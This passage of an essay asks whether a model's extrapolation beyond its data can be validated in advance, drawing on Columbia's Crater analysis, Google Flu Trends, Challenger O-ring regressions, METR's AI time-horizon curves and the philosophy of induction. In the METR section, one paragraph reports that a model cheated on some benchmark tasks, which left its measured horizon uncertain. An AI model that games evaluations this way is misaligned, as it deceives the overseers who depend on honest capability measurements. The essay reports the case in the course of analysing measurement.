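# Whether a Model's Extrapolation Beyond Observed Data Can Be Validated in Advance

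## What counts as extrapolation, and what would it take to validate it?

Extrapolation is the use of a fitted model for conditions outside those its data cover. Engineers extrapolate when they judge how a structure will behave under an untested load, and doctors do when they give infants a drug that has been tried only in adults. Extrapolation is common and often succeeds, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it will.

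A well-documented case comes from the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Boeing analysts estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reported that August that the tests behind Crater had used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches. The analysts entered a piece of about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. Nobody had tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle.

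Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this result because the formula ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile and had overstated the damage in the small-debris tests. The second reason was also an extrapolation, since it assumed that a formula that overstated damage from 3 cubic inches of debris would also overstate it from 1,200. For the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, the analysts used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It indicated penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. One scenario had the foam hitting at 21 degrees, but the analysts reasoned that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. CAIB's findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, state that the foam critically damaged the leading edge. Columbia broke up on re-entry and its seven crew died. The fatal damage was not to the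 tiles, so the accident does not show whether Crater's figure was too high or too low. CAIB wrote that Crater's precision "is unknown" outside its validated limits.

### The observed range and the continuation assumption

A fitted model is a rule that predicts an outcome from inputs, with constants adjusted to agree with data. The observed range, which statisticians call the support, is the set of conditions those data cover. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, formally distinguish interpolation from extrapolation when the target is the average of an outcome *Y* at a given input *x*. Inference about that average is interpolation if *x* lies inside the support of the inputs *X*, and extrapolation if it lies outside.

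A case can fall within the tested range of every input and still lie outside the data. If all the tests took place on hot dry days and cold wet days, a hot wet day is within the tested ranges of both temperature and humidity, but no test resembles it. Checking each input separately can therefore show that a case is extrapolation, but can't rule it out. Columbia's foam was within the tested range for speed (about 700 feet per second, against a limit of 810) but far outside it for diameter (6 inches, against a limit of 2). William Oberkampf, a simulation consultant, makes a related point in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a discussion published by the engineering association NAFEMS. Strictly, engineers have assessed a model's accuracy only at the points where they ran experiments. The validation domain is the cloud those points form in a space of many dimensions,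 and accuracy varies within it. So interpolation also requires an assumption about accuracy between the points, though nearby data limit what can go wrong.

Extrapolation needs a stronger assumption, called the continuation assumption, that the fitted relationship also holds outside the observed range. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the versions in use into three groups. In the first, the analyst assumes that one formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere. In the second, the analyst assumes only that some property carries over, for instance that the outcome keeps rising with the input or repeats with a fixed period. The third relies on a mechanism, such as a physical law. Many methods rely on an unstated version of the assumption. For example, a model made of decision trees predicts a flat line beyond its data. Extrapolation is impossible without some such assumption, because the distribution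 of the data does not determine the target outside the support of that distribution.

A forecast always extrapolates in time, because its date is later than any in the data, yet most forecasts for next week are harmless. The date matters only as a stand-in for other conditions, such as the season, the strain of a virus or people's habits, which may or may not have changed.

### What a held-out test measures

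The usual check on a fitted model is the held-out test. The analyst sets part of the data aside, fits the model to the rest, and then averages the model's errors on the part set aside. In symbols, with *n* held-out cases and a loss ℓ that scores each miss, the result is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This number estimates the expected error, which is the model *f*'s average error over endlessly many new cases from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for inferring the expected error from this number. The held-out data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

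The third condition is the easiest to meet. If a model errs on 100 of 1,000 held-out cases, a standard 95 percent interval for its expected error runs from about 8.1 to 11.9 percent. With 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, the interval narrows to about 9.4 to 10.6 percent. More cases from the same source make the estimate more precise, but it still applies only to that source.

Exchangeability is the assumption that links old cases to new ones. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy this, and so do cards from a shuffled deck, even though they are not independent. Under this assumption, a new case is just one more member of the group. If there are 99 held-out cases and one new one, and every order is equally probable, the new case has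 a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest error, ignoring ties, however good or bad the model is.

A case outside the observed range is not interchangeable with the cases inside it, just as anyone could tell a suitcase-sized block of foam from a tray of ice chips. A random held-out sample therefore gives no guarantee for an extrapolation, even when the analyst carries out the test perfectly.

### Four claims about a model

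People who call a model "validated" may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The model fits the data used to build it.
2. It predicts data held back from the fitting.
3. It has predicted well in use so far.
4. It will predict well in the new conditions.

Google Flu Trends met the first three and then failed the fourth. Google launched the service in November 2008 to estimate, from the volume of certain searches, the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Its developers chose those searches from 50 million common queries by how well they correlated with official surveillance. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) put the national R² (the share of variation that the estimates account for) at 0.91 for the fitting period. The developers also held out one flu season, and *Assessing Google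 Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported that the correlations there were comparable to those in the fitting seasons. In live use up to March 2009, R² stayed at or above 0.75 nationally and regionally.

Then a new influenza virus, pandemic H1N1, arrived in spring. Cook and colleagues, most of them Google staff, report that the correlation with official figures fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.290 during its first wave. By Olson and colleagues' measure, the service registered about 3 percent of the excess illness that doctors' reports showed. The earlier results were still true, but the five years of data held only seasonal flu. Whether people would search the same way during another kind of outbreak was an open question, and Cook and colleagues write that before one occurred, "there was no way to test this hypothesis".

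Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the pandemic, and the new version correlated at 0.945 with the first wave. But the fitting data now included the first wave, so this figure supports only the first claim. In the winter of 2012–13, the rebuilt model estimated a peak of 10.6 percent of doctor visits, while surveillance recorded 6.1 percent. *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 analysis, cites a news report in *Nature* that the estimates were more than double the official ones. That winter's epidemic was an ordinary seasonal one, so the model's users had little reason to think they were extrapolating.

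### Covariate shift and concept shift

Any difference between the conditions that produced the data and those of use is a distribution shift. Two kinds matter most here. In a covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. In a concept shift the rule itself changes. Suppose that a clinic diagnoses flu in every patient who has a fever and in nobody else:

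| | Original data | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Flu among patients with fever | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Flu among patients without fever | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong diagnoses | 16% | 25% | 24% |

In the original data, the clinic misdiagnoses about 40 percent of the fifth of patients who have a fever and 10 percent of the rest, for a total error of 8 + 8 = 16 percent. In the second column, a larger share of patients have a fever, and the error rises to 25 percent even though the relationship between fever and diagnosis hasn't changed. An analyst who knew the new mix of patients, and knew that this relationship had held, could have calculated that figure from the old data. In the third column, a different virus has begun to cause most of the fevers. The error rises by almost as much, but the thermometer readings look the same as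 before.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) reports that in medicine the two kinds of shift occur together more often than not. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, where people label images consistently, whereas changes in the rule are common in tables of social and economic data, because the tables leave out variables that matter. Flu Trends suffered at least partly from a concept shift. During the pandemic, people searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia at a given level of illness, and searches about complications had made up over 40 percent of the original model's query volume.

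Extrapolation in the strict sense fits neither definition well. Suppose that infants start coming to the clinic and that the old data contain none. We can't say whether the rule for infants has changed, because the old data don't determine one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves the general point. The usual measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old and new rules over the new inputs, and this average can take arbitrary values where those inputs fall outside the old support. The paper instead pairs new inputs mostly with nearby old ones and compares outcomes across each pair. This makes the quantity well defined, but estimating it requires outcomes from the new conditions, which are not available in advance.

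### Valid for which prediction?

Validation here means establishing that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. Oberkampf uses the word more narrowly, for measuring accuracy under tested conditions, which is "not a statement of good, bad, or adequate". Under the first definition, a model can be valid only for particular uses. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a model may give valid predictions of some quantities in some circumstances and not of others. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but engineers rely on it daily because its errors don't significantly affect the quantities they need.

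Flu Trends shows how much a model's validity depends on its use. In the pandemic's second wave, the original model's estimates still correlated at 0.916 with surveillance data and peaked in the right week, but their typical error in size was nearly four times the pre-pandemic level. A hospital could have used the model to tell when the wave had peaked, but would have been badly misled if it had used it to decide how many beds to open.

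Vicente Romero of Sandia National Laboratories objects to approving a model once and then carrying that approval over to other conditions. *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, his 2005 paper, argues that a model that has passed its accuracy test is still not ready for extrapolation. The analyst must first attach to it the uncertainty of the experiments that tested it. Romero reports having seen perhaps hundreds of claims to a "validated model" that skipped this step. He is right to present the step as a minimum, because noise in the old experiments doesn't measure how much the relationship might change in new conditions.

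In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formulation, a measurement together with assumptions implies an inference. For an extrapolation, the measurement is the model's record on existing data, the inference is the fourth claim, and the assumptions must include the continuation assumption. Validating the extrapolation means supporting that assumption.

### Three standards of assurance

How much support an extrapolation needs depends on the standard of validation. The most demanding standard is proof in advance, which means showing from existing data, with no further assumption about the new conditions, that the error there will stay below a stated limit. Impossibility results rule this out in general. Conditional proofs are easier to obtain. Suppose that a curve has reached 20 at *x* = 10 and that its slope has stayed between 1 and 3 throughout the data. If the slope stays within those limits, the curve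 must lie between 22 and 26 at *x* = 12. The only uncertainty is whether the slope will do so. Pfister and Bühlmann derive bounds of this kind for many inputs at once.

A lower standard is to have good reasons in advance, meaning evidence or knowledge that makes the continuation assumption more credible than its rivals without ruling out that it is false. The stronger bottom layer of Columbia's tiles was such a reason, because it concerned how a tile resists penetration by debris of any size. The formula's tendency to overstate damage from small debris was a much weaker reason, because nobody had shown why that tendency should persist for debris with 400 times the volume. Oliver and colleagues propose a procedure for testing such reasons in models built on physical theory.

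Protection after the fact requires arrangements that detect a failed extrapolation, or limit the harm, once the model is in use. Official flu figures arrived a week or two behind Google's estimates, so anyone who compared the two could see the errors within weeks. During Columbia's 16 days in orbit, CAIB found, NASA staff made three separate requests for images of the wing, and managers declined to pursue them. Images might have replaced the estimate with an observation before re-entry. Such protection can make it tolerable to rely on an extrapolation that remains unvalidated, provided that the failure shows early enough and someone can still act on it.

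## Why can models that fit the past equally well disagree about the future?

Suppose that someone measures an outcome at the inputs *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and finds the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The line f(x) = x fits these data perfectly. So does

g(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

whatever the constant *c*, because one of the factors is zero at each measured input. At *x* = 5 the line gives 5, while the longer formula gives 5 + 120c, since 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120. With c = 1/120 the prediction is 6, with c = 1 it is 125, and with c = −1/24 it is 0. To reach any other value *y*, set c = (y − 5)/120.

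Both formulas fit the noiseless data exactly, so a better fit can't decide between them. A fifth measurement at *x* = 4 that also fell on the line would rule out every *c* except zero. But multiplying the extra term by (*x* − 4) gives a new formula that passes through all five points, and its value at *x* = 5 is again 5 + 120*c*.

Measurements between the points limit *c* if the true curve has this shape. Between 0 and 3, the product x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) has a maximum absolute value of 1. If dense measurements showed that the curve stays within 0.1 of the line throughout that interval, *c* would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The prediction could still be anything from −7 to 17 at *x* = 5, and from −494 to 514 at *x* = 10. Without the assumption about shape, the measurements would not limit the prediction at all, because a curve can follow the line exactly up to *x* = 3 and then bend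 by any amount.

This point is related to David Hume's argument about induction. Machine-learning researchers call a version of it underspecification, in which models with equal test scores behave differently in use. Nobody would choose c = 1 without a reason, but the choice is harder when several of the rival curves are reasonable.

### The O-rings at 31 °F

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. A presidential commission traced the accident to an O-ring, a seal in a booster rocket joint, which had failed in the cold. The 23 earlier flights had launched at temperatures between 53 and 81 °F. Challenger launched at 31 °F, 22 degrees colder than any of them.

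Technicians had examined the boosters after each flight. According to the records in *Case study*, a textbook account of the disaster, all four flights launched at 63 °F or colder had O-ring damage in the type of joint that later failed. Only three of the 19 warmer flights had such damage.

Statisticians usually describe such data with logistic regression, an S-shaped curve in which the probability *p* that an O-ring suffers damage depends on the temperature *T*:

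p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bT)).

The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* fits this curve with a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, which gives each of the six O-rings a damage probability of 26 percent at 53 °F and 82 percent at 31 °F. Another published set of damage counts, which appears to record slightly different things, gives 99 percent at 31 °F. Even with the first set, a standard 95 percent interval around the 82 percent figure runs from about 16 to 99 percent. That interval reflects uncertainty about *a* and *b*, but not about whether the curve is logistic.

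A step curve, with one damage probability below 65 °F and another above it, fits about as well as the logistic curve. On the four coldest flights, 5 of 24 O-rings had damage, or 21 percent, and on the others 4 of 114 did, or 3.5 percent, so the step curve predicts 21 percent at 31 °F. The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed outcomes. It is −29.6 for the step curve and −30.2 for the logistic curve, so the step curve fits slightly better, though it has the advantage of a cutoff chosen after looking at the data. Rubber keeps stiffening as it gets colder, which is a good reason to doubt that the risk levels off, but that reason comes from knowledge of rubber and not from the 23 flights.

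Statisticians have argued about this extrapolation for decades. Siddhartha Dalal, Bruce Hoadley and a colleague published a statistical analysis of the flights in 1989, which Michael Lavine challenged, and the dispute continued in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991). In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (2008), Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz went further and called logistic regression and its relatives inherently deficient for forecasts outside the sampled range. In their alternative, experts supply a prior probability of damage and consider how strong the effect of temperature might be. The model then gives a probability for 31 °F under each assumed strength, and the decision maker picks one of them or a lower bound. This shows where judgement enters but can't replace it, because there are no flights below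 53 °F to test which strength is right.

The data did support a weaker conclusion, which assumes only that colder weather does not make O-rings safer. On that assumption, the 21 percent O-ring damage rate on the coldest flights is a rough minimum for 31 °F, and if the six O-rings behave independently, the chance of damage to at least one is about 75 percent or more. Luck is also a poor explanation for the pattern, because if temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 250 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the coldest four were picked out after seeing the data. The flights could not give the probability of a disaster, because all seven damaged flights had returned safely.

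On the night before the launch, Robert Lund, the head of engineering at the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, recommended waiting for at least 53 °F. He withdrew the advice under pressure from NASA. The engineers' chart left out the 16 flights without damage. The remaining seven showed no visible trend, so the data looked inconclusive. Plotting all 23 flights would have corrected this mistake about the observed range. Lund's original advice didn't require fitting a curve, because it would have kept the launch within the temperatures already tried.

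### Four curves for METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of their progress. Its staff time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR first estimates the horizon *h* of each system from

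p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a human the time *t*, σ is the logistic curve, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It then draws a straight line through log *h* against the release dates. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with *h* doubling at regular intervals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023.

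A reanalysis from early 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaced the straight line with four curves in turn. All of them describe an underlying ability that determines how hard a task a system can do. The linear curve corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and the quadratic to growth that keeps accelerating. The power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve has a ceiling. Judged by a score explained below, they fit almost equally well. Their forecasts for two lengths of task are as follows:

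| Curve | Constants | One month: average date (95% interval) | 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

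Some forecasters tie the 125-year threshold to the arrival of AI that can fully automate coding. No task in METR's set exceeds 30 hours, so the threshold is thousands of times longer than any of them. Each interval in the table covers uncertainty about one curve's constants, but not about which curve is right. Someone who trusted only the linear curve would give almost no weight to December 2029, the quadratic curve's average date.

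A conclusion that looks firm within one family of curves may not hold in another. The reanalysis's power-law fit ruled out slowing growth, but the saturating curve, in which growth eventually stops, fitted about as well.

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, replied that the reanalysis had used only METR's newer data. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period, which starts in 2019. When the reanalysis added the older systems, the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from about 6 points to about 3, so the older data did not help distinguish between the curves. They did show a kink around the middle of 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well, and the reanalyst doubted that data from before the kink help with forecasting. Deciding whether to include those data requires a judgement about which part of the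 past the future will resemble.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued for a ceiling. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems and found that its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison measures errors in raw time, so the few systems with the longest horizons dominate it. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fair and that data alone cannot rule out either exponential growth or a plateau.

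METR objects to curves with a ceiling because an S-curve looks like an exponential at first. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, small changes in the early data can then produce very different ceilings. While an exponential is below 1 percent of the ceiling, the matching S-curve differs from it by less than 1 percent. The S-curve falls to half the exponential only when the exponential reaches the ceiling. METR's time-horizon estimates for individual systems have typically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement would hardly reveal a slowdown before the horizon had reached half its final value.

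### What the measurements of 2026 favour

The S-curve with its steepest point in June 2025 reaches exactly half its ceiling at that point. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released that August, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could hardly be above five hours. In February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but a five-hour ceiling is hard to defend, while a 500-hour ceiling would still be consistent with the result.

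The same measurement is much weaker evidence about whether growth is exponential or faster. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Steady growth with a doubling time of 131 days would have raised the horizon to about 7 hours over that period, which is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

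The task set cannot measure later systems well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer. It also describes METR's attempt in June to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Exponential growth from Opus 4.6 at the recent rate would have reached about 25 hours by then. The result is below every accelerating curve or far above the exponential, depending on how the cheating is scored. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

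In November METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that the systems remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The same month METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as 1.3 to 3 times.

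These measurements count against an early plateau. Ge and colleagues had also proposed a more elaborate curve, with separate S-curves for basic ability and for reasoning, which stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The November results show no sign of levelling off on tasks with checkable answers. They favour growth that is at least exponential, and probably faster than the trend since 2019. They do not show whether the growth rate has risen once and will now stay constant, or will keep rising. The two possibilities look similar so far but imply very different dates for 125-year tasks.

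Forecasts also depend on what one measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend, while two broader capability indices do not. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of AI use in their own work. At 80 percent success, a benchmark-based estimate for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the OpenAI horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Real work involves different tasks from the benchmarks,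 so a curve that predicted benchmark results perfectly could still be wrong about performance at work.

### Why a better score does not pick the right curve

The reanalysis of METR's data compared its four curves by leave-one-out cross-validation, a held-out test repeated so that each observation is the missing one once. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the missing observations yields

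ELPD-LOO = Σ log p(yᵢ | all the other data).

A higher total is better. This score is a stricter test than fit alone, because a model that had memorised its data would predict the missing observations badly. But every term in the sum concerns a past result, so two curves that give the same probabilities to those results get the same score, however much their predictions for 2032 differ.

Bayes' rule shows what is left to decide between them. For two curves *A* and *B*,

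P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

If both curves make the data equally probable, the last ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds. This happens in the reanalysis. The reanalysis also included a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, and the estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior assumption. One of the original paper's authors makes a similar point in a later note for METR about a forecast by the AI Futures group. The forecast date for AI automating coding ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on how fast growth accelerates, and there is little data on that acceleration.

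If we knew that one of the candidate curves held at all dates, a clear difference in scores would be a reason to give more credence to the curve with the better record, including its predictions about the future. But that condition is the continuation assumption, which the scores don't test.

The fact that a trend survives changes of method also does little to show that it will continue. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This is good evidence that the doubling time describes the past correctly, but an exponential that is about to level off would pass the same check.

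### What simplicity can contribute

When the scores are nearly tied, most people choose the simplest curve. Inside the observed range, this is statistically sound because each extra constant gives a model another way to fit the noise in its data. In March 2026 an analyst at METR compared the usual method, which estimates a separate slope β for each AI system, with a version in which all systems share one slope. The analyst held back whole families of related tasks and used each version to predict the results, and the shared-slope version predicted them better.

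Simplicity also rules out arbitrary rival models. In the polynomial example, any value of *c* other than zero needs a reason that the data don't provide. Someone who chooses *c* = 1 has to explain why it should be 1 rather than 2 or −7.

The usual penalties for complexity are too small to help much in choosing between models' predictions outside the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of constants minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. For the O-rings, the logistic curve has two constants and an AIC of 64.4. The step curve has three, counting the cutoff, and an AIC of 65.2. The difference is a trivial 0.8, and it favors the logistic curve only because that curve has one fewer constant. It gives no reason to believe the logistic curve's estimate of an 82 percent risk at 31 °F over the step curve's 21 percent.

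Which curve is simplest also depends on the scale. If we measure the outcome in the polynomial example by w = y − c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) instead of *y*, the longer formula becomes the straight line w = x, and the original line gains the extra term. Nelson Goodman's argument about induction relies on a similar change of vocabulary. This scale is obviously artificial, but METR's time horizons involve a real choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that is straight when measured in human time may curve when measured by difficulty for AI.

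Choosing the simpler model can even lead to the wrong curve when the data come only from the early part of a process. Bacteria in a flask multiply exponentially until food runs short. An exponential needs two constants, a starting number and a growth rate, while an S-curve needs a third for the maximum population. In the early hours both fit equally well, so choosing the simpler model means choosing the exponential. Someone who knows the size of the flask would choose the S-curve from the start, because the food is limited.

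## Can any test on existing data prove that a pattern will continue?

No score on past results could decide between the logistic curve and the step curve for the O-rings. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that no test on existing data can prove that a pattern will continue, and computer scientists have since proved formal versions of this conclusion. Their proofs also show what an assumption must do to support an extrapolation.

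### Hume's argument

Hume asked what entitles anyone to conclude from past cases that the next one will be like them. In modern terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any argument that a pattern will continue is either deductive or drawn from experience.
2. No deductive argument from the record alone can prove it, because a change tomorrow would not contradict anything in the record.
3. An argument from experience needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
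4. That premise is what the argument was meant to establish.

A deduction can still succeed if it adds a premise about the unobserved cases, such as a limit on how steeply a curve can rise. Hume's question then applies to that premise.

The usual reply, that extrapolation has a good record, also assumes that a pattern will continue. If 19 of an analyst's last 20 extrapolations were right, we can expect the next to succeed only by assuming that it resembles the earlier ones. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, finds the same assumption underlying scientific practice. Scientists expect the theory that has best predicted new experiments so far to keep doing so, and cross-validation applies this idea to statistical models.

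Hume's argument doesn't make it improbable that a pattern will continue. It applies to interpolation and held-out tests as much as to extrapolation, since exchangeability is itself a claim about cases nobody has seen. So it gives no reason to trust Flu Trends less in a pandemic than in an ordinary winter. The pandemic differs because predicting it requires extrapolation, which needs an extra assumption.

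### Goodman's riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that accepting Hume's missing premise, that nature is uniform, still doesn't settle what to predict. In his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the green pattern continues, emeralds first examined after that date will be green, but if the grue pattern continues, they will be blue.

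We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition refers to a date. Suppose a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word whose definition refers to a date. The artificial scale in the earlier polynomial example has the same symmetry. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions. This is sensible, but it relies on a past record, so Hume's argument applies to it too.

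The riddle also arises in practice. Up to March 2009, the only influenza in the Flu Trends data was seasonal, so the searches that tracked influenza in general also tracked seasonal influenza. The estimates would have been right during the pandemic if the general pattern had continued, but they could fail even if the seasonal pattern continued. "The pattern will continue" therefore has no definite meaning until someone states which quantities are related, how, and under what conditions.

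### Two worlds with the same data

Hume's point about arguments can be proved briefly for prediction procedures. Suppose a curve behaves identically in two worlds up to *x* = 10, where it reaches 20, but at *x* = 12 it reaches 24 in world A and 40 in world B. All the data come from the range up to 10, so every possible data set is equally probable in both worlds. A procedure that predicts 24 is off by 16 in world B. Predicting 32 minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still off by 8 in both worlds.

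The same reasoning covers tests of a model. Suppose the model predicts 24, and someone devises a test, using only existing data, to decide whether to approve it for use at *x* = 12. The model is equally likely to pass in world A and world B. If it passes 95 percent of the time when the extrapolation is right, it also passes 95 percent of the time when the extrapolation is wrong. Making the test stricter would raise the failure rate equally in both worlds.

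An assumption helps only if it excludes one of the worlds. The slope limit of 3 from the earlier example would exclude world B. One way to examine any claim that an extrapolation has been validated is to describe a world with the same data in which the model fails, and ask what rules that world out.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

David Wolpert and others published the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. They compare learning methods across all possible worlds instead of two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose that someone has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. There are four possibilities for the other two:

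| Which untried kinds are tasty | Errors when predicting "neither" | Errors when predicting "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other prediction also averages one error. In general, the theorems average over every possible rule linking inputs to outcomes, with equal weight on each, and count errors only on inputs missing from the data. On that average, all learning methods do equally well, so cross-validation is no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the model with the worst held-out score.

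This result depends heavily on the equal weights, which amount to tossing a fair coin for each untried bowl, so the six bad ones carry no information about the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this in effect assumes learning is impossible. Other weights give very different answers. Suppose breakfast has been tasty on 20 mornings in a row. If every sequence of 21 mornings is equally probable, the chance of a tasty breakfast tomorrow is still 50 percent. If instead every long-run *frequency* of tasty mornings is equally probable, the chance is 21/22, or about 95 percent. Only the second choice permits learning from experience, though both look like neutral ways to represent ignorance.

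Wolpert replies that the theorems do not assume that equal weights describe the world. In another version, which averages over all possible weightings, a method that beats another under some weightings does correspondingly worse under the rest. So we can't justify a method just by saying that the real world is not a series of coin tosses. We also have to say how it differs and defend that claim. Wolpert is right, and this point matters more for validation than the slogan that all methods are equal. The two-worlds argument doesn't average over possible worlds, so it still applies if someone rejects such averages.

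Learning theorists usually count errors on all new cases from the same source, including inputs already in the data. Wolpert's narrower count, which leaves those inputs out, is the relevant one for extrapolation because every new input is missing from the data.

### A bound with a term that nobody can measure in advance

Computer scientists study a more hopeful setting called domain adaptation, in which the analyst has inputs and outcomes from one set of conditions, the source, but only inputs from another, the target. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, give the example of predicting heart disease from age and cholesterol in patients in Budapest and in Long Beach, California. The analyst has diagnoses for the Budapest patients but not for the Long Beach patients. The two groups differ in age, and a straight-line rule fitted to the Budapest patients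 works poorly for those in Long Beach.

The best-known guarantee for this setting comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any rule *h* from a chosen class of rules *H*, it limits the target error:

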